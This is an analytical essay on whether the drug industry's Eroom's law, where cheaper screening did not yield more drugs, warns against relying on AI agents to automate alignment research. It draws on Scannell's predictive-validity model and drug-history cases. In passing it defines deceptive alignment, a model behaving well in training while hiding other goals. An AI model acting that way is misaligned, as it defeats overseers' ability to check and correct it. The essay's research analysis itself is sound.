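# How far the drug-discovery precedent applies to AI-automated alignment research

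## What is the drug-discovery analogy meant to show about alignment research?

The number of new drugs approved in the US per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. This trend is called Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips. The decline is odd because drug companies got much better at many separate laboratory tasks over the same period. They could make, test and analyse compounds at a small fraction of the old cost, yet the average new drug still became more and more expensive to find.

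Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. AI companies have begun to hand parts of it to AI agents, which propose methods, run experiments and report the results. The hope for this automated alignment research is that a very large volume of cheap work will let safety keep pace with rapidly improving AI systems. The drug-discovery analogy is a warning about that hope, because pharmaceutical companies also bought an enormous amount of cheap research and got fewer drugs for each dollar.

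### From a target to an approved drug

A drug project usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that researchers think plays a part in a disease. To find a compound that acts on it, they run a screen, testing many compounds against the target and keeping the few that show activity. Chemists pick the most promising of these as leads and alter their structure to make them stronger, safer and easier for the body to absorb. Researchers test the resulting candidates in isolated cells and then in animals. Faunalytics' *Lost In Translation* explains that a candidate has to look both effective and safe in animals before it is tested in people.

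Human trials come in three phases. In Phase I, doctors give the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to learn what doses people tolerate. Phase II is the first substantial test of whether the drug works in patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rely heavily on those results. Roughly nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail, even though they have already passed lengthy cell and animal tests. Gilman (2025), writing in a trade publication, says this failure rate has not changed in more than thirty years.

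High-throughput screening automated one part of this path. Robots dispense tiny amounts of liquid into plastic plates with hundreds or thousands of wells, each holding the target and a different compound, and a detector picks up which wells show a reaction. A company can test a very large collection of compounds this way in weeks. New synthesis methods supplied the collections by combining chemical building blocks in bulk instead of making one molecule at a time. Researchers still had to choose the target and work out whether a reaction in a well meant anything for a sick person, and the automation did not shorten Phase III trials.

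The figures that made the contrast famous come from a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell, a researcher on drug-industry productivity, and three colleagues, who coined the term Eroom's law. They estimated that drug approvals per billion dollars fell about eighty-fold between 1950 and 2010. They contrasted this with an 800-fold increase in the number of compounds a chemist could make and a tenfold cut in the cost of screening them. Scannell's later essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, puts the fall at roughly a hundredfold, equivalent to halving every nine years for sixty years. The essay adds other tools that improved or became cheaper, including X-ray crystallography, computer-aided drug design and DNA sequencing, which outpaced even computer chips.

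Eroom's law describes a decline in the number of new drugs approved per dollar of R&D spending, which happened because spending grew, not because approvals fell. According to Scannell, the FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010 and has approved roughly twice as many since. The number of approvals per dollar has also risen modestly since 2010, partly because companies moved towards rare diseases, where each new drug has fewer eligible patients.

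### What alignment researchers do, and what agents now do for them

An alignment researcher might worry, for example, that a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. The researcher has to find a way to measure this, build a test for it, try a new way of training the model, and check whether the behaviour changed in situations the training did not cover. Other work is less experimental. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science and gets feedback from experiments, from conceptual alignment research, where the main way to evaluate a piece of work is to think hard about it.

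Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides the field more finely, by how soon AI can take each part over:

- specified technical work, such as running a set of benchmarks on a new model;
- open-ended technical work within a known area, such as designing a new test for flattery;
- formalization, such as defining "deceptive alignment" (a model behaving well in training while holding other goals) precisely enough that a test for it measures the right thing;
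- strategic judgment, such as deciding what the field should work on.

The analogy only requires a rough division of research into execution and judgment. Execution is carrying out a research task once somebody has specified it. Research judgment, which people in AI often call research taste, is deciding what to work on, which measure to trust and what a result shows. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two interviewees argued instead that AI systems can produce many ideas, and that the hard part is telling the bad ones from the good.

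The line between execution and judgment is blurry in practice, because even an agent that "only executes" makes many small judgments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that even automated red teaming, in which an agent tries to provoke another model into bad behaviour, involves choices about which behaviours to look for and how to read the results.

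Still, the current division of labour is fairly clear. In work that Anthropic published in August 2026, its model Claude worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy. For each one, it searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, trained models and tested them. The company's researchers had decided beforehand that success would be judged by scores on existing public benchmarks, and that the models must not lose general ability.

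OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for all of the company's AI research, not alignment alone. By mid-August 2026, agents there worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the supply of computing power had also grown. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. That share probably understates their part in decisions, since a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. But OpenAI also states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

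### The argument, premise by premise

The analogy is aimed at an optimistic view stated clearly in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which reports an earlier experiment with teams of Claude agents. The company grants that current models may lack research taste, but suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for it. Agents that run many cheap experiments could "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with excellent taste would have reached directly. The same phrase is used about the drug industry. In an interview with Scannell, Decoding Bio lists a "brute-force bias" among the causes of Eroom's law, meaning the habit of overestimating how much molecular biology and the screening of huge compound libraries raise the odds that a molecule will work in people.

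No published work appears to set out the full argument from Eroom's law to alignment research, so the argument below is a reconstruction, given in its strongest form.

1. In drug discovery, execution became far cheaper.
2. Output per dollar fell all the same.
3. The cause was that judgment did not keep up: companies could test many more candidates, but could not tell any better which of them would help patients.
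4. Alignment research is a similar search, with many candidate methods, few good ones, and imperfect filters between a candidate and the outcome that finally matters.
5. AI is raising execution faster than it is raising judgment.

Therefore cheap AI research may yield little real progress on alignment, however many experiments the agents run.

The first two premises rest on the industry figures and are hardly in dispute. Premise 3 draws on Scannell's claim that "quality beats quantity" when researchers choose among drug candidates. On this view, a test with high predictive validity, which Scannell and co-authors define as the correlation between a test's scores and a drug's usefulness in people, is generally worth more than the ability to test tens or even hundreds of times as many candidates. The reconstruction adds a step, because Scannell criticizes cell assays and animal models, not scientists'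 judgment. Bad assays count as a failure of judgment only because judgment here includes deciding which measure to trust. Scannell also doesn't blame bad models alone. The OECD essay gives at least as much weight to the growing stock of cheap generic drugs, which a new drug has to beat.

Bowkis and colleagues are the main source for premise 4. Nobody can safely put a possibly dangerous AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers study proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the outcome they care about. They give models honesty tests, read signals from inside the network, and experiment on weaker models that they have deliberately trained to have a flaw. Drug companies use cell cultures and mice in roughly the same way.

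Two other works compare AI safety with medicine. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) likens today's safety evaluations to early drug approvals, which took the absence of visible harm in small trials as evidence of safety until disasters such as thalidomide led to stricter ones. This comparison concerns standards of proof, not how much research a dollar buys. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* uses the comparison to make a hopeful argument. An AI can't be trained directly on whether its idea cures Alzheimer's disease either, because the answer takes too long to arrive, so AI companies that want automated scientists in any field will have to learn to train good judgment without quick feedback. If they succeed, alignment research benefits too. A reader who fully accepts premise 4 can still draw this conclusion from it.

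The closest published statement of premise 5 comes from Africa, who argued in March 2026 that AI was rapidly automating technical execution but would not substantially automate the real bottleneck, formalization and strategic judgment, within 18 months. Some evidence since then suggests otherwise. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolated the skill of designing experiments from the skill of coding them, and the best model tested beat the human experts. But the tasks came with a research problem already chosen and with quick, reliable scoring, the two things alignment researchers most often lack.

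*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) makes a more general version of the argument. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, expects that once machine reasoning is plentiful, science will run short of other things: good selection of questions, access to the physical world, validation, and institutions that can be held accountable for decisions. DeBardeleben considers the objection that capable agents should make selection and validation easier too, since both involve reasoning, and replies that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. For alignment, the missing measurement would be how a more powerful system behaves once it has real opportunities to do harm.

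### What an analogy can establish

In its most modest form, the analogy uses the drug industry as a counterexample. Someone who argues that experiments will soon be a hundred times cheaper, and that much more progress must follow, is assuming that cheaper experiments always lead to much more progress. Pharmaceutical research from 1950 to 2010 shows that they don't always. This argument needs only the first two premises, so it holds however little proteins have in common with language models. But it shows only that cheap experiments can coincide with poor returns, not how likely that is in a new field.

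The analogy predicts a similar decline in alignment research only if the feature the two fields share caused the decline in drug discovery. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* reports the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo's view that the main driver was instead the cost of clinical trials, and that policy is probably the best way to lower it. If that is right, or if competition from old generics explains most of the decline, there is no particular reason to expect alignment research to repeat it, even if its filters are as bad as a mouse model of Alzheimer's. The same is true if drug discovery declined because it used up the easy targets, unless alignment research is also running out of easy problems.

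The argument also doesn't explain why output per dollar would fall rather than stagnate. If execution takes up half the cost of a project and then becomes free, a fixed budget buys twice as many results, and cheaper execution can't raise output any further. Judgment that fails to improve limits the gain in this way, but it can't push output per dollar below where it started. For output per dollar to fall eighty-fold, something must have got worse. Scannell proposes a gradual decline in the quality of the disease models still in commercial use, and the analogy is much stronger if alignment research has a counterpart to it. Without one, the precedent supports a forecast of disappointing gains but not of shrinking returns.

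The analogy would fail at premise 4 if results were easy to check reliably, as they can be in mathematics. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to an internal model and in October 2026 released 722 manuscripts, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. Brute force worked there because a computer can reject a wrong proof with almost no effort. The parts of alignment research with this kind of check should behave more like mathematics than like drug discovery.

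Some differences also make alignment look worse. A drug remains the same molecule after approval. The workshop report *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) calls the pharmaceutical analogy a useful heuristic but warns against extending it uncritically, because AI systems change through updates and retraining. An alignment method that passed every test on one model may need to be tested again on the next.

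Output per dollar is the right measure for an investor, but alignment researchers care mostly about whether enough good work exists before more powerful systems arrive. The drug industry kept its yearly number of approvals roughly steady through decades of falling productivity by spending more. An AI company with very cheap agents could likewise tolerate a very low yield if it can recognise the successes. Mistaking a failure for a success does more harm in alignment, however. A useless drug that passes tests in mice usually fails in a trial, at great expense, before doctors prescribe it widely. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

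## How can testing far more candidates fail to yield more drugs?

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, express mathematically the claim that drug companies tested more compounds without getting better at recognising the good ones. They model drug discovery as a search through a very large pool with few good candidates, where researchers see only imperfect test scores. In their model, a company can test ten times as many candidates and gain very little, though under other conditions the same increase helps considerably.

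### Scores, outcomes and thresholds

Each candidate in the model has two numbers. The decision variable, Y, is its score on a decision tool, such as how tightly it binds to a protein in a screen or how much it helps a sick mouse. An experienced chemist's gut feeling is also a decision tool. The reference outcome, R, is how well the candidate would do on what ultimately matters, which for a drug is usually approval after human trials.

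Researchers send a candidate forward if its score Y reaches a threshold y. The candidate is good if its outcome R reaches a threshold r, so a higher r makes good candidates rarer. The tool's predictive validity, ρ, is the correlation between Y and R across the whole pool. At ρ = 0 the scores are unrelated to the outcome, and at ρ = 1 they rank the candidates perfectly.

What a company wants to know is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of selected candidates that turn out to be good:

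PPV = P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

The denominator is the proportion of the pool that passes the test, and the numerator is the proportion that passes and is also good. Scannell and Bosley calculate them by assuming that Y and R follow a bivariate normal distribution. Each variable then follows a bell curve, and a scatter plot of one against the other forms a cloud that is round at ρ = 0 and narrows towards a line as ρ approaches 1. Both variables are measured in standard deviations from their averages.

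In the model, higher throughput allows a higher y. A laboratory that tests 100 candidates to pick one can require a score in the top 1%, at least 2.33 standard deviations above average. If it tests 1,000, it can require the top 0.1%, or 3.09 standard deviations. Human trials are so expensive that a company can run only a limited number, and faster screening mainly lets it be more selective about which candidates enter them. If the number of trial slots is fixed, the number of drugs produced depends on the PPV.

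Any high score is partly merit and partly error. In this model, a candidate's expected R is its score multiplied by ρ. At ρ = 0.4, a compound that scores four standard deviations above average is expected to be only 1.6 above average in R, and the rest of its score is luck or some quirk of the test. Testing more compounds turns up higher scores, but more than half of the increase is error too. The increase is also small, because very high scores are rare under a bell curve. Going from the best 1 in 10,000 to the best 1 in 100,000 raises the threshold only from 3.7 to 4.3 standard deviations.

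### When a better test beats a bigger screen

Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, raising ρ by 0.1 increased the PPV more than testing ten times as many candidates did. Under some conditions, it could offset a hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 small and fail to notice it amid the experimental noise.

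*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues) gives an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good and the company picks the best-scoring one of every 10,000. Raising the test's predictive validity (ρ) from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the share of picks that are good (the PPV) from 5% to 10%. To get the same improvement with the old test, the company would have to screen about 40 times as many compounds.

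The better test doesn't always give the better result, however. The table below applies the formula to two companies, each searching a pool in which 1% of candidates are good. One company already tests 10,000 candidates for each one it selects, and the other tests 100.

| | Candidates tested per selection | ρ | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large screen | 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| with ten times the throughput | 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
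| with a better test | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Small screen | 100 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| with ten times the throughput | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| with a better test | 100 | 0.6 | 0.19 |

The company with the large screen should clearly prefer the better test. If its ρ stayed at 0.4, it would need about eighty times the throughput to reach a PPV of 0.35. The company with the small screen gains more from testing extra candidates, because a tenfold increase in throughput raises its threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations, a bigger step than the large screen gets from the same increase. For the small screen, a rise of 0.1 in ρ is equivalent to only about a fourfold increase in throughput.

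The rarity of good candidates also matters. When Scannell and Bosley tried a pool in which only 1 in 100,000 was good, extra throughput helped a lot if ρ was high but hardly at all if ρ was low.

The share of alignment ideas that are good depends on what counts as good. If an idea has to improve a model's score on a test for flattery, a large share of sensible proposals may qualify. The published figures would then be a poor guide, because they cover pools in which at most a tenth of the candidates are good. If an idea has to keep a far more capable system honest, the share could be 1% or much less, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate it.

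The benefit of more testing also depends on how strongly researchers already select. A human group that tries a few dozen variations of a method and keeps the best one is selecting weakly, like the company with the small screen, and should benefit from testing more. Agents that try many thousands of variations would be closer to the company with the large screen. If the model applies to alignment research, the early rounds of automation should bring the largest gains, and multiplying the number of experiments again should add less each time unless the tests also improve.

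The comparison between ρ and throughput also leaves out how hard each is to improve. Raising ρ by 0.1 may take years of work on a new disease model, while a tenfold increase in throughput may take little effort if AI agents supply it. In that case, increasing throughput would make sense even though it does less good. Extra testing is also most useful when the test is good. Scannell told Decoding Bio that quality plus quantity is the best combination, but that AI fed with data from poor biological models only produces wrong answers faster.

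As long as ρ is above zero and stays the same, more testing never lowers the PPV in this model. But a small fall in ρ, like the one Scannell proposes for the industry's disease models, can outweigh a large increase in testing. For the large screen in the table, a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 would cancel an eighty-fold increase in throughput. Scannell and Bosley suspect that the most predictive disease models fell out of use once they had yielded good drugs.

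Real tests can also produce extreme errors more often than a bell curve predicts. If a test occasionally gives a wildly inflated score, most of the top scores in a huge screen will be such errors, and screening more candidates can make the selection worse. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results.

### Several tests in a row

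Drug companies pass candidates through a series of tests, and Scannell and Bosley used a simulation to check whether several mediocre tests in a row can work as well as one good test. In their simulation, 10% of the candidates are good, and each test passes only candidates whose scores would be in the top 10% of the original pool. Each test correlates with the other tests exactly as well as it does with the outcome.

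With a single test at ρ = 0.9, the company screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With two tests at ρ = 0.7 it screens 33, and with three at ρ = 0.6 it screens 70. The single test also gives the highest PPV of the three. Each added test raises the PPV but also rejects good candidates that happen to score badly on it. With four tests at ρ = 0.3, the company screens about 739 candidates for each good one, and about half of the candidates that pass all four are still bad.

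A further test adds much less if it makes the same mistakes as earlier tests. Suppose a company keeps the top tenth of candidates on a test with ρ = 0.5. The survivors' true quality averages 0.88 standard deviations above the pool's. The company then adds another test with ρ = 0.5 and again requires a top-tenth score. If the two sets of scores are uncorrelated, the survivors' average doubles to about 1.75. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, it rises only to about 0.98, and the company could have got almost the same result by slightly raising the cutoff on the first test.

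A drug that works through some peculiarity of mouse biology may pass tests in two strains of mice for the same irrelevant reason. The second test then adds very little information about the drug's effect in people, even though it seems to confirm the first. The same would be true of two alignment benchmarks that use similar prompts and the same AI model as judge.

An extra test can even make selection worse. If the near-copy has a correlation of only 0.3 with the outcome, the average quality of the selected candidates falls to about 0.78, below what the original test achieved alone. Among candidates with equal scores on the original test, those that score higher on the near-copy then tend to be worse, because the near-copy adds mostly error. Scannell and Bosley conclude that researchers can't treat a disease model as valid merely because its results agree with those of other models.

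The same reasoning applies to a dispute in cancer research. Some researchers complain that different collections of cancer cell lines give inconsistent results for the same drugs, while others defend the collections by arguing that the results agree well. Scannell and colleagues point out that the pooled results would be more useful if the critics were right. However, fewer candidates pass independent tests. In the example above, only 1% pass two uncorrelated tests, compared with about 7% for the near-copies, so the company has to start with many more candidates.

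Scannell used this reasoning when deciding to co-found Etheros, a company developing drugs for degenerative brain diseases. Its compounds had protected nerve cells in 12 blinded studies of macaques, rats, mice and pigs, in conditions ranging from crushed spines to normal ageing. Models of these diseases are usually wrong, but Scannell argues that these ones should be wrong in different ways, which he jokingly calls "uncorrelated wrongness". The argument is consistent with the mathematics, but Scannell has a financial stake in the compounds, and the argument holds only if the animals don't share some weakness as models of people.

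### Why the evidence is mostly historical

Nobody knows ρ for most of the tools that drug companies use. Companies test only a tiny fraction of compounds in people, and those have already passed the earlier tests, so companies never learn which of the rejected ones would have worked. Scannell and colleagues note that even with representative data, distinguishing confidently between a correlation of 0.5 and one of 0.7 would take hundreds of candidates.

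Throughput is much easier to count and report to management than how well a screen predicts success. Companies' financial methods make this imbalance worse. According to *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (2025), the standard way to value a drug project doesn't account for the quality of the decisions at each step. It gives each stage a fixed chance of success, as if the results of one stage had no bearing on the next. A manager could therefore easily show what a faster screen would save, but had no comparable figure for a more predictive one.

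Without direct measurements, the case for the model has to come from episodes in which the tests changed and the results changed with them.

### Antibacterial drugs in the 1930s and around 2000

In the early 1930s the German scientist Gerhard Domagk tested dyes on infected mice to find a drug against streptococcal infections. In 1932 one dye protected the mice even though it did nothing to the bacteria in a culture dish. Further chemistry led to Prontosil, which Lewis (2013), in *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery*, calls the first useful antibiotic. Gut bacteria split Prontosil and release the part that works, so a test-tube screen would have missed it. Lewis thinks Domagk screened no more than several hundred dyes, and contrasts this with modern libraries of about ten million compounds, which had produced nothing comparable.

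The modern effort began after scientists sequenced the first complete bacterial genome in 1995. Companies could then look for genes that bacteria need to survive, make the corresponding proteins and screen huge libraries of compounds against them. In *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007), GlaxoSmithKline describes evaluating more than 300 genes and running 70 high-throughput screening campaigns over seven years. *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases* reports that 16 of the campaigns produced hits and five led to compounds worth developing further.

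Other companies did no better. Scannell and colleagues cite a count of more than 125 antibacterial screens, run by 34 companies against 60 targets, that produced no credible candidate for development. AstraZeneca also reviewed its antibacterial research. *Are the physicochemical properties of antibacterial compounds really different from other drugs?* describes a similar pattern at both companies. Screens often found few hits, and most hits failed when chemists tried to turn them into compounds that killed bacteria, even if they blocked the target protein very well.

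Lewis's main explanation is that the compounds couldn't get into the bacteria, or couldn't stay there. Many bacteria have an outer membrane that keeps drugs out, and pumps that expel whatever leaks through. A screen against a purified protein includes neither, so a compound can score well and still be useless as a drug. The genes that bacteria need in a laboratory dish may also differ from those they need inside an animal. Domagk's tests in infected mice covered all of this at once, along with whether the compound was poisonous and whether it reached the infection.

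Scannell and colleagues use their model to show how testing far more candidates can fail to yield more drugs. They compare the best of 200 compounds on a test with ρ = 0.8 with the best of ten million on a test with ρ = 0.2. If 1 in 1,000 compounds works in people, the formula gives the best of the 200 about an 11% chance of working and the best of the ten million about 2%. Both values of ρ are illustrative, because nobody measured it for either test.

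*Antibacterial Discovery* offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve ρ. It argues that the fatal mistake was assuming that the libraries contained anything like an antibiotic, since antibiotics are often much larger and more complex than the molecules chemists normally make. In the model's terms, the pool had too few good candidates for any test to find. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk also had very limited chemistry to work with. They also consider whether Domagk had an easier task, because the later companies wanted drugs that work against many kinds of bacteria, but answer that the industry found plenty of such drugs between the 1940s and 1960s with tests Domagk would have recognised.

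That answer has two weaknesses. According to Lewis, most of the antibiotics of that period came from soil bacteria, so the industry was using a different pool of candidates as well as a different test. Domagk is also famous because his search succeeded, and a fair comparison would include the small animal screens of the 1930s that found nothing.

Later successes are better evidence that the test mattered. Lewis identifies bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug introduced in 2012, as the first antibiotic to come out of high-throughput screening. Janssen found it in a commercially available library, but screened the compounds against living bacteria, using a fast-growing relative of the species that causes tuberculosis. *Halogen-Containing Drugs in 2025* reports that the FDA approved zoliflodacin for gonorrhoea on 12 December 2025. The drug belongs to a new chemical class, and *A 2.8 Å Structure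 of Zoliflodacin in a DNA Cleavage Complex* traces it to a compound Pharmacia found by testing on whole bacteria. These are only two drugs, but they suggest that large-scale screening can work for antibiotics when the test includes the barrier a drug has to cross.

Lewis also suspects that some attempts to improve screening threw away good compounds. Companies introduced a check to remove substances that damage cells indiscriminately, such as detergents. The antibiotic metronidazole, which becomes highly reactive inside certain bacteria, would fail this check. Drugs of this type all date from the 1950s, when the world's screening libraries held fewer than 10,000 compounds. Libraries have since grown about a thousandfold without yielding another such drug.

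### The hepatitis C replicon

Hepatitis C allows a cleaner comparison because the disease stayed the same while the test changed. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989 but could barely grow it in cells. When they infected a culture, they often couldn't tell newly made viral RNA, the virus's genetic material, from the RNA they had put in. They could test compounds on some viral proteins produced separately, but such tests tend to predict antiviral effects in patients much less well than tests in cells.

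About ten years later, the virologist Volker Lohmann and colleagues created the replicon, a shortened viral genome that copies itself inside cells but can't make a complete virus. Researchers could add the gene for the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, so the brightness of a culture showed how much the genome was copying itself. Companies could now screen large libraries of compounds and quickly see whether a change to a compound improved it. According to Scannell and colleagues, replicons were essential to discovering most of the first wave of drugs that attack the virus directly, and to developing all of them. These drugs, which include sofosbuvir, cure patients quickly and replaced treatments that were hard to tolerate and often didn't work.

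A replicon is in some ways less realistic than an infected cell, since it lacks the virus's outer structure and never completes the viral life cycle. It was still a better tool for deciding which compounds to pursue, because it gave a clear signal and kept the copying machinery that the drugs had to block. This is somewhat encouraging for alignment researchers who experiment on small or artificially flawed models, since a simplified system can be highly predictive if it preserves the mechanism that a remedy has to act on.

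The replicon also made high-throughput screening useful, so this case supports having both good tests and many candidates. But hepatitis C suited this approach because it has a single known cause and researchers can check whether the virus has gone. An equivalent of the replicon for depression or Alzheimer's disease would be much harder to build.

### Iterative chemistry and fixed libraries

Chemists can also change the candidates, which the decision model treats as a fixed pool. In the early 1970s a group that included the pharmacologist James Black was developing drugs to reduce stomach acid. As Scannell recalls from conversations with Brian Warrington, a chemist who worked on the project, the group optimised some compounds in live animals. One experiment could measure acid production, how the compound moved through the body and its side effects. Each round was slow and expensive, but the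 chemists learned a great deal from it and used the results to design the next few compounds.

By the 1980s and 1990s, companies increasingly started from a single protein. They screened a ready-made library of compounds for those that bound to it most tightly, ran a standard set of cheap laboratory tests, and left more realistic biological tests until later. In the early years of this approach, Scannell told Decoding Bio, chemists optimised for potency first and produced compounds that were very poor in other respects. By the time more realistic tests exposed the problems, it was too late to fix them. Black's group avoided this because it measured several properties in parallel from the start, so a compound that bound more tightly but caused worse side effects would not have looked like progress.

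Iteration also makes good candidates more common with every round, provided that each new compound is a modified version of the best earlier ones and that compounds with better measurements tend to be better candidates. Scannell and Bosley acknowledge that the starting proportion of good candidates matters, but leave it out of their analysis. Their figures therefore don't reflect how much a researcher can learn from a few informative experiments.

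Companies that screened libraries still iterated by modifying the hits. The main difference was what guided the modifications. Scannell and Singh (2025) argue in *The predictive validity crisis* that some early AI drug companies repeated the mistake by choosing tests that suited machine learning but captured little of human disease. By contrast, they write, every major class of antidepressants came from giving compounds to people and observing the effects, which is about as slow and as predictive as a test can be.

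Small iterative projects did not reliably succeed either. The fluoroquinolones, one of the most successful families of antibiotics, came from a focused effort in the 1960s to improve an unremarkable compound called nalidixic acid. But Lewis counts only one other class of synthetic antibiotic in the fifty years before 2013, and reports that all similar projects failed. Lewis concludes that the field needs a systematic way to produce many promising compounds, and proposes measuring which molecules enter bacteria and using the results to build new screening libraries.

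## Did execution outrunning judgment cause Eroom's law?

The 2012 paper that coined the term Eroom's law gave four main causes for the decline. New drugs had to compete with effective older ones, regulators became more cautious, companies habitually increased spending, and they put too much faith in molecular biology and brute-force screening. Only the misplaced faith in screening supports premise 3, which holds that companies tested more candidates without learning to judge them better. The other causes would have made new drugs more expensive even if everyone's judgment had been excellent. When Decoding Bio asked whether the four causes still hold, Scannell called them broadly correct for 1950 to 2010.

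### Competition from old drugs

The 2012 paper called this the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles' catalogue, the old records were free, and nobody ever tired of them. Drug companies are in a similar position. When a patent expires, other manufacturers can copy the drug, and its price often falls to around a tenth of what it was, although it works as well as before. According to Scannell, these generic copies have grown from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now. The OECD essay calls this growing stock of cheap medicines arguably the most important reason for the decline.

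Effective existing drugs also make new ones more expensive to test. A drug that would beat a placebo by 20 percentage points might beat an existing treatment by only 5. A trial needs roughly 16 times as many patients to detect the smaller difference, because the required number is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference.

Companies can escape the competition by moving to diseases that lack good treatments, such as advanced Alzheimer's and some metastatic cancers. But researchers have already tried and failed to treat most of these diseases, often because no laboratory model predicts what will help patients. This move partly caused the decline in disease-model quality that premise 3 relies on. Companies have little use for a predictive model once the drugs it helped to find are cheap, so the average model in commercial use can get worse even if researchers judge models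 as well as before.

### Regulation and the cost of trials

After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, the US Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Later scandals led regulators to ask for more evidence, and they rarely relaxed the rules. *Managing risks in drug discovery* gives diabetes as an example. In 2008, after safety problems with other drugs, including the painkiller rofecoxib, the FDA called for long-term heart-safety trials of every new diabetes drug.

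Econlib's *The Dismal Economics of Drug Development* focuses on this cause and argues that the FDA has steadily increased the number of participants a trial needs and the cost of each one. Scannell would now rename the "cautious regulator" problem, because regulators probably reflect what the public expects. Few people would want doctors to experiment on patients as freely as they did in 1950.

Tighter rules also changed what the productivity figures count. A drug the FDA approved in 1955 did not need proof that it worked, yet it counts as one approval, just like a drug that passed several large trials in 2005. Part of the measured decline therefore reflects money spent on better evidence.

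Cost studies give some support to Ruxandra Teslo's argument that trial costs are the main driver. Century of Bio cites a 2024 report prepared for the US Department of Health and Human Services, in which the three clinical phases account for about 68% of the out-of-pocket cost of developing a drug and non-clinical research for only 7%. On those figures, making non-clinical research free would yield just 8% more drugs per dollar. The shares leave out the cost of failed projects, many of which end before human trials, so non-clinical work takes up more of a company's whole budget. But even if it took up 30%, making it free would yield only about 40% more drugs per dollar.

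This suggests a simpler explanation than premise 3. Cheap execution may have helped so little because it reduced only a small part of the total cost, however good anyone's judgment was. This explanation is less certain for the early decades, since preclinical research may have taken a larger share of budgets when trials were smaller and simpler.

The cost of trials has risen a great deal, though the available figures are rough. George Yancopoulos, a co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, has said that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000. He compares an ordinary early figure with the top of today's range and doesn't adjust for inflation, so the real increase for an average trial must be well below fiftyfold. Outside the Beltway's *US Losing Edge in Medical Research* quotes a newspaper article in which Teslo writes that the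 average cost of producing the evidence needed to open a Phase I trial has doubled since 2017.

Some of this expense looks avoidable. Australia has run faster and cheaper Phase I trials for three decades without meaningfully compromising safety, according to a reading list titled *Why clinical trials are broken and how to fix them*. Manufacturing rules explain part of the difference. US researchers often have to make an experimental treatment in facilities that meet mass-production standards, even if only a handful of people will receive it (Teslo, *Clinic-in-the-Loop*). Australian rules are more flexible. In *Why clinical trials are inefficient*, Kroetsch (2025), who used to work at the FDA, blames companies as well as regulators, arguing that companies treat each trial as a unique project when they should standardise the process and cut its cost.

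Expensive trials can also make researchers' judgment worse, so Teslo's explanation partly overlaps with premise 3. Teslo's main example is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells from a patient's blood, engineer them to recognise a protein on cancer cells, and put them back. The first versions killed tumour cells in the laboratory but gave patients little lasting benefit. Researchers found out why by tracking the engineered cells in patients' blood during small trials, usually with fewer than ten patients. The cells recognised and killed cancer cells but did not last long.

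Immunologists already knew that such cells need an additional activating signal to keep working, so the next versions supplied one. In a study published in 2011, the new cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and lasted for months. The FDA approved the first CAR-T therapy in 2017, after a trial in which 82% of patients went into complete remission.

If each of those small trials had cost ten times as much, researchers would have run fewer of them and known less about which design to try next. Critics of Teslo's proposals say that cheaper trials would lead companies to test more bad drugs instead of designing better ones. Teslo replies that researchers use what they learn from trials to improve the next candidate, so the chance of success isn't fixed. Scannell agrees with much of this, and wrote an essay with Teslo in 2025 arguing for more human trials.

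### Spending that followed profits

For several decades, drug companies could afford to be undisciplined. In Scannell's data, returns on research were unusually high from the 1960s until about 2000. The industry's net income was roughly twice its research spending in the early 1960s, but research spending now exceeds net income. Companies that expected high returns often responded to a problem by adding people and money, and a bigger research budget also brought status. On the podcast Beginner's Mind, Scannell said average quality goes down when capital is freely available.

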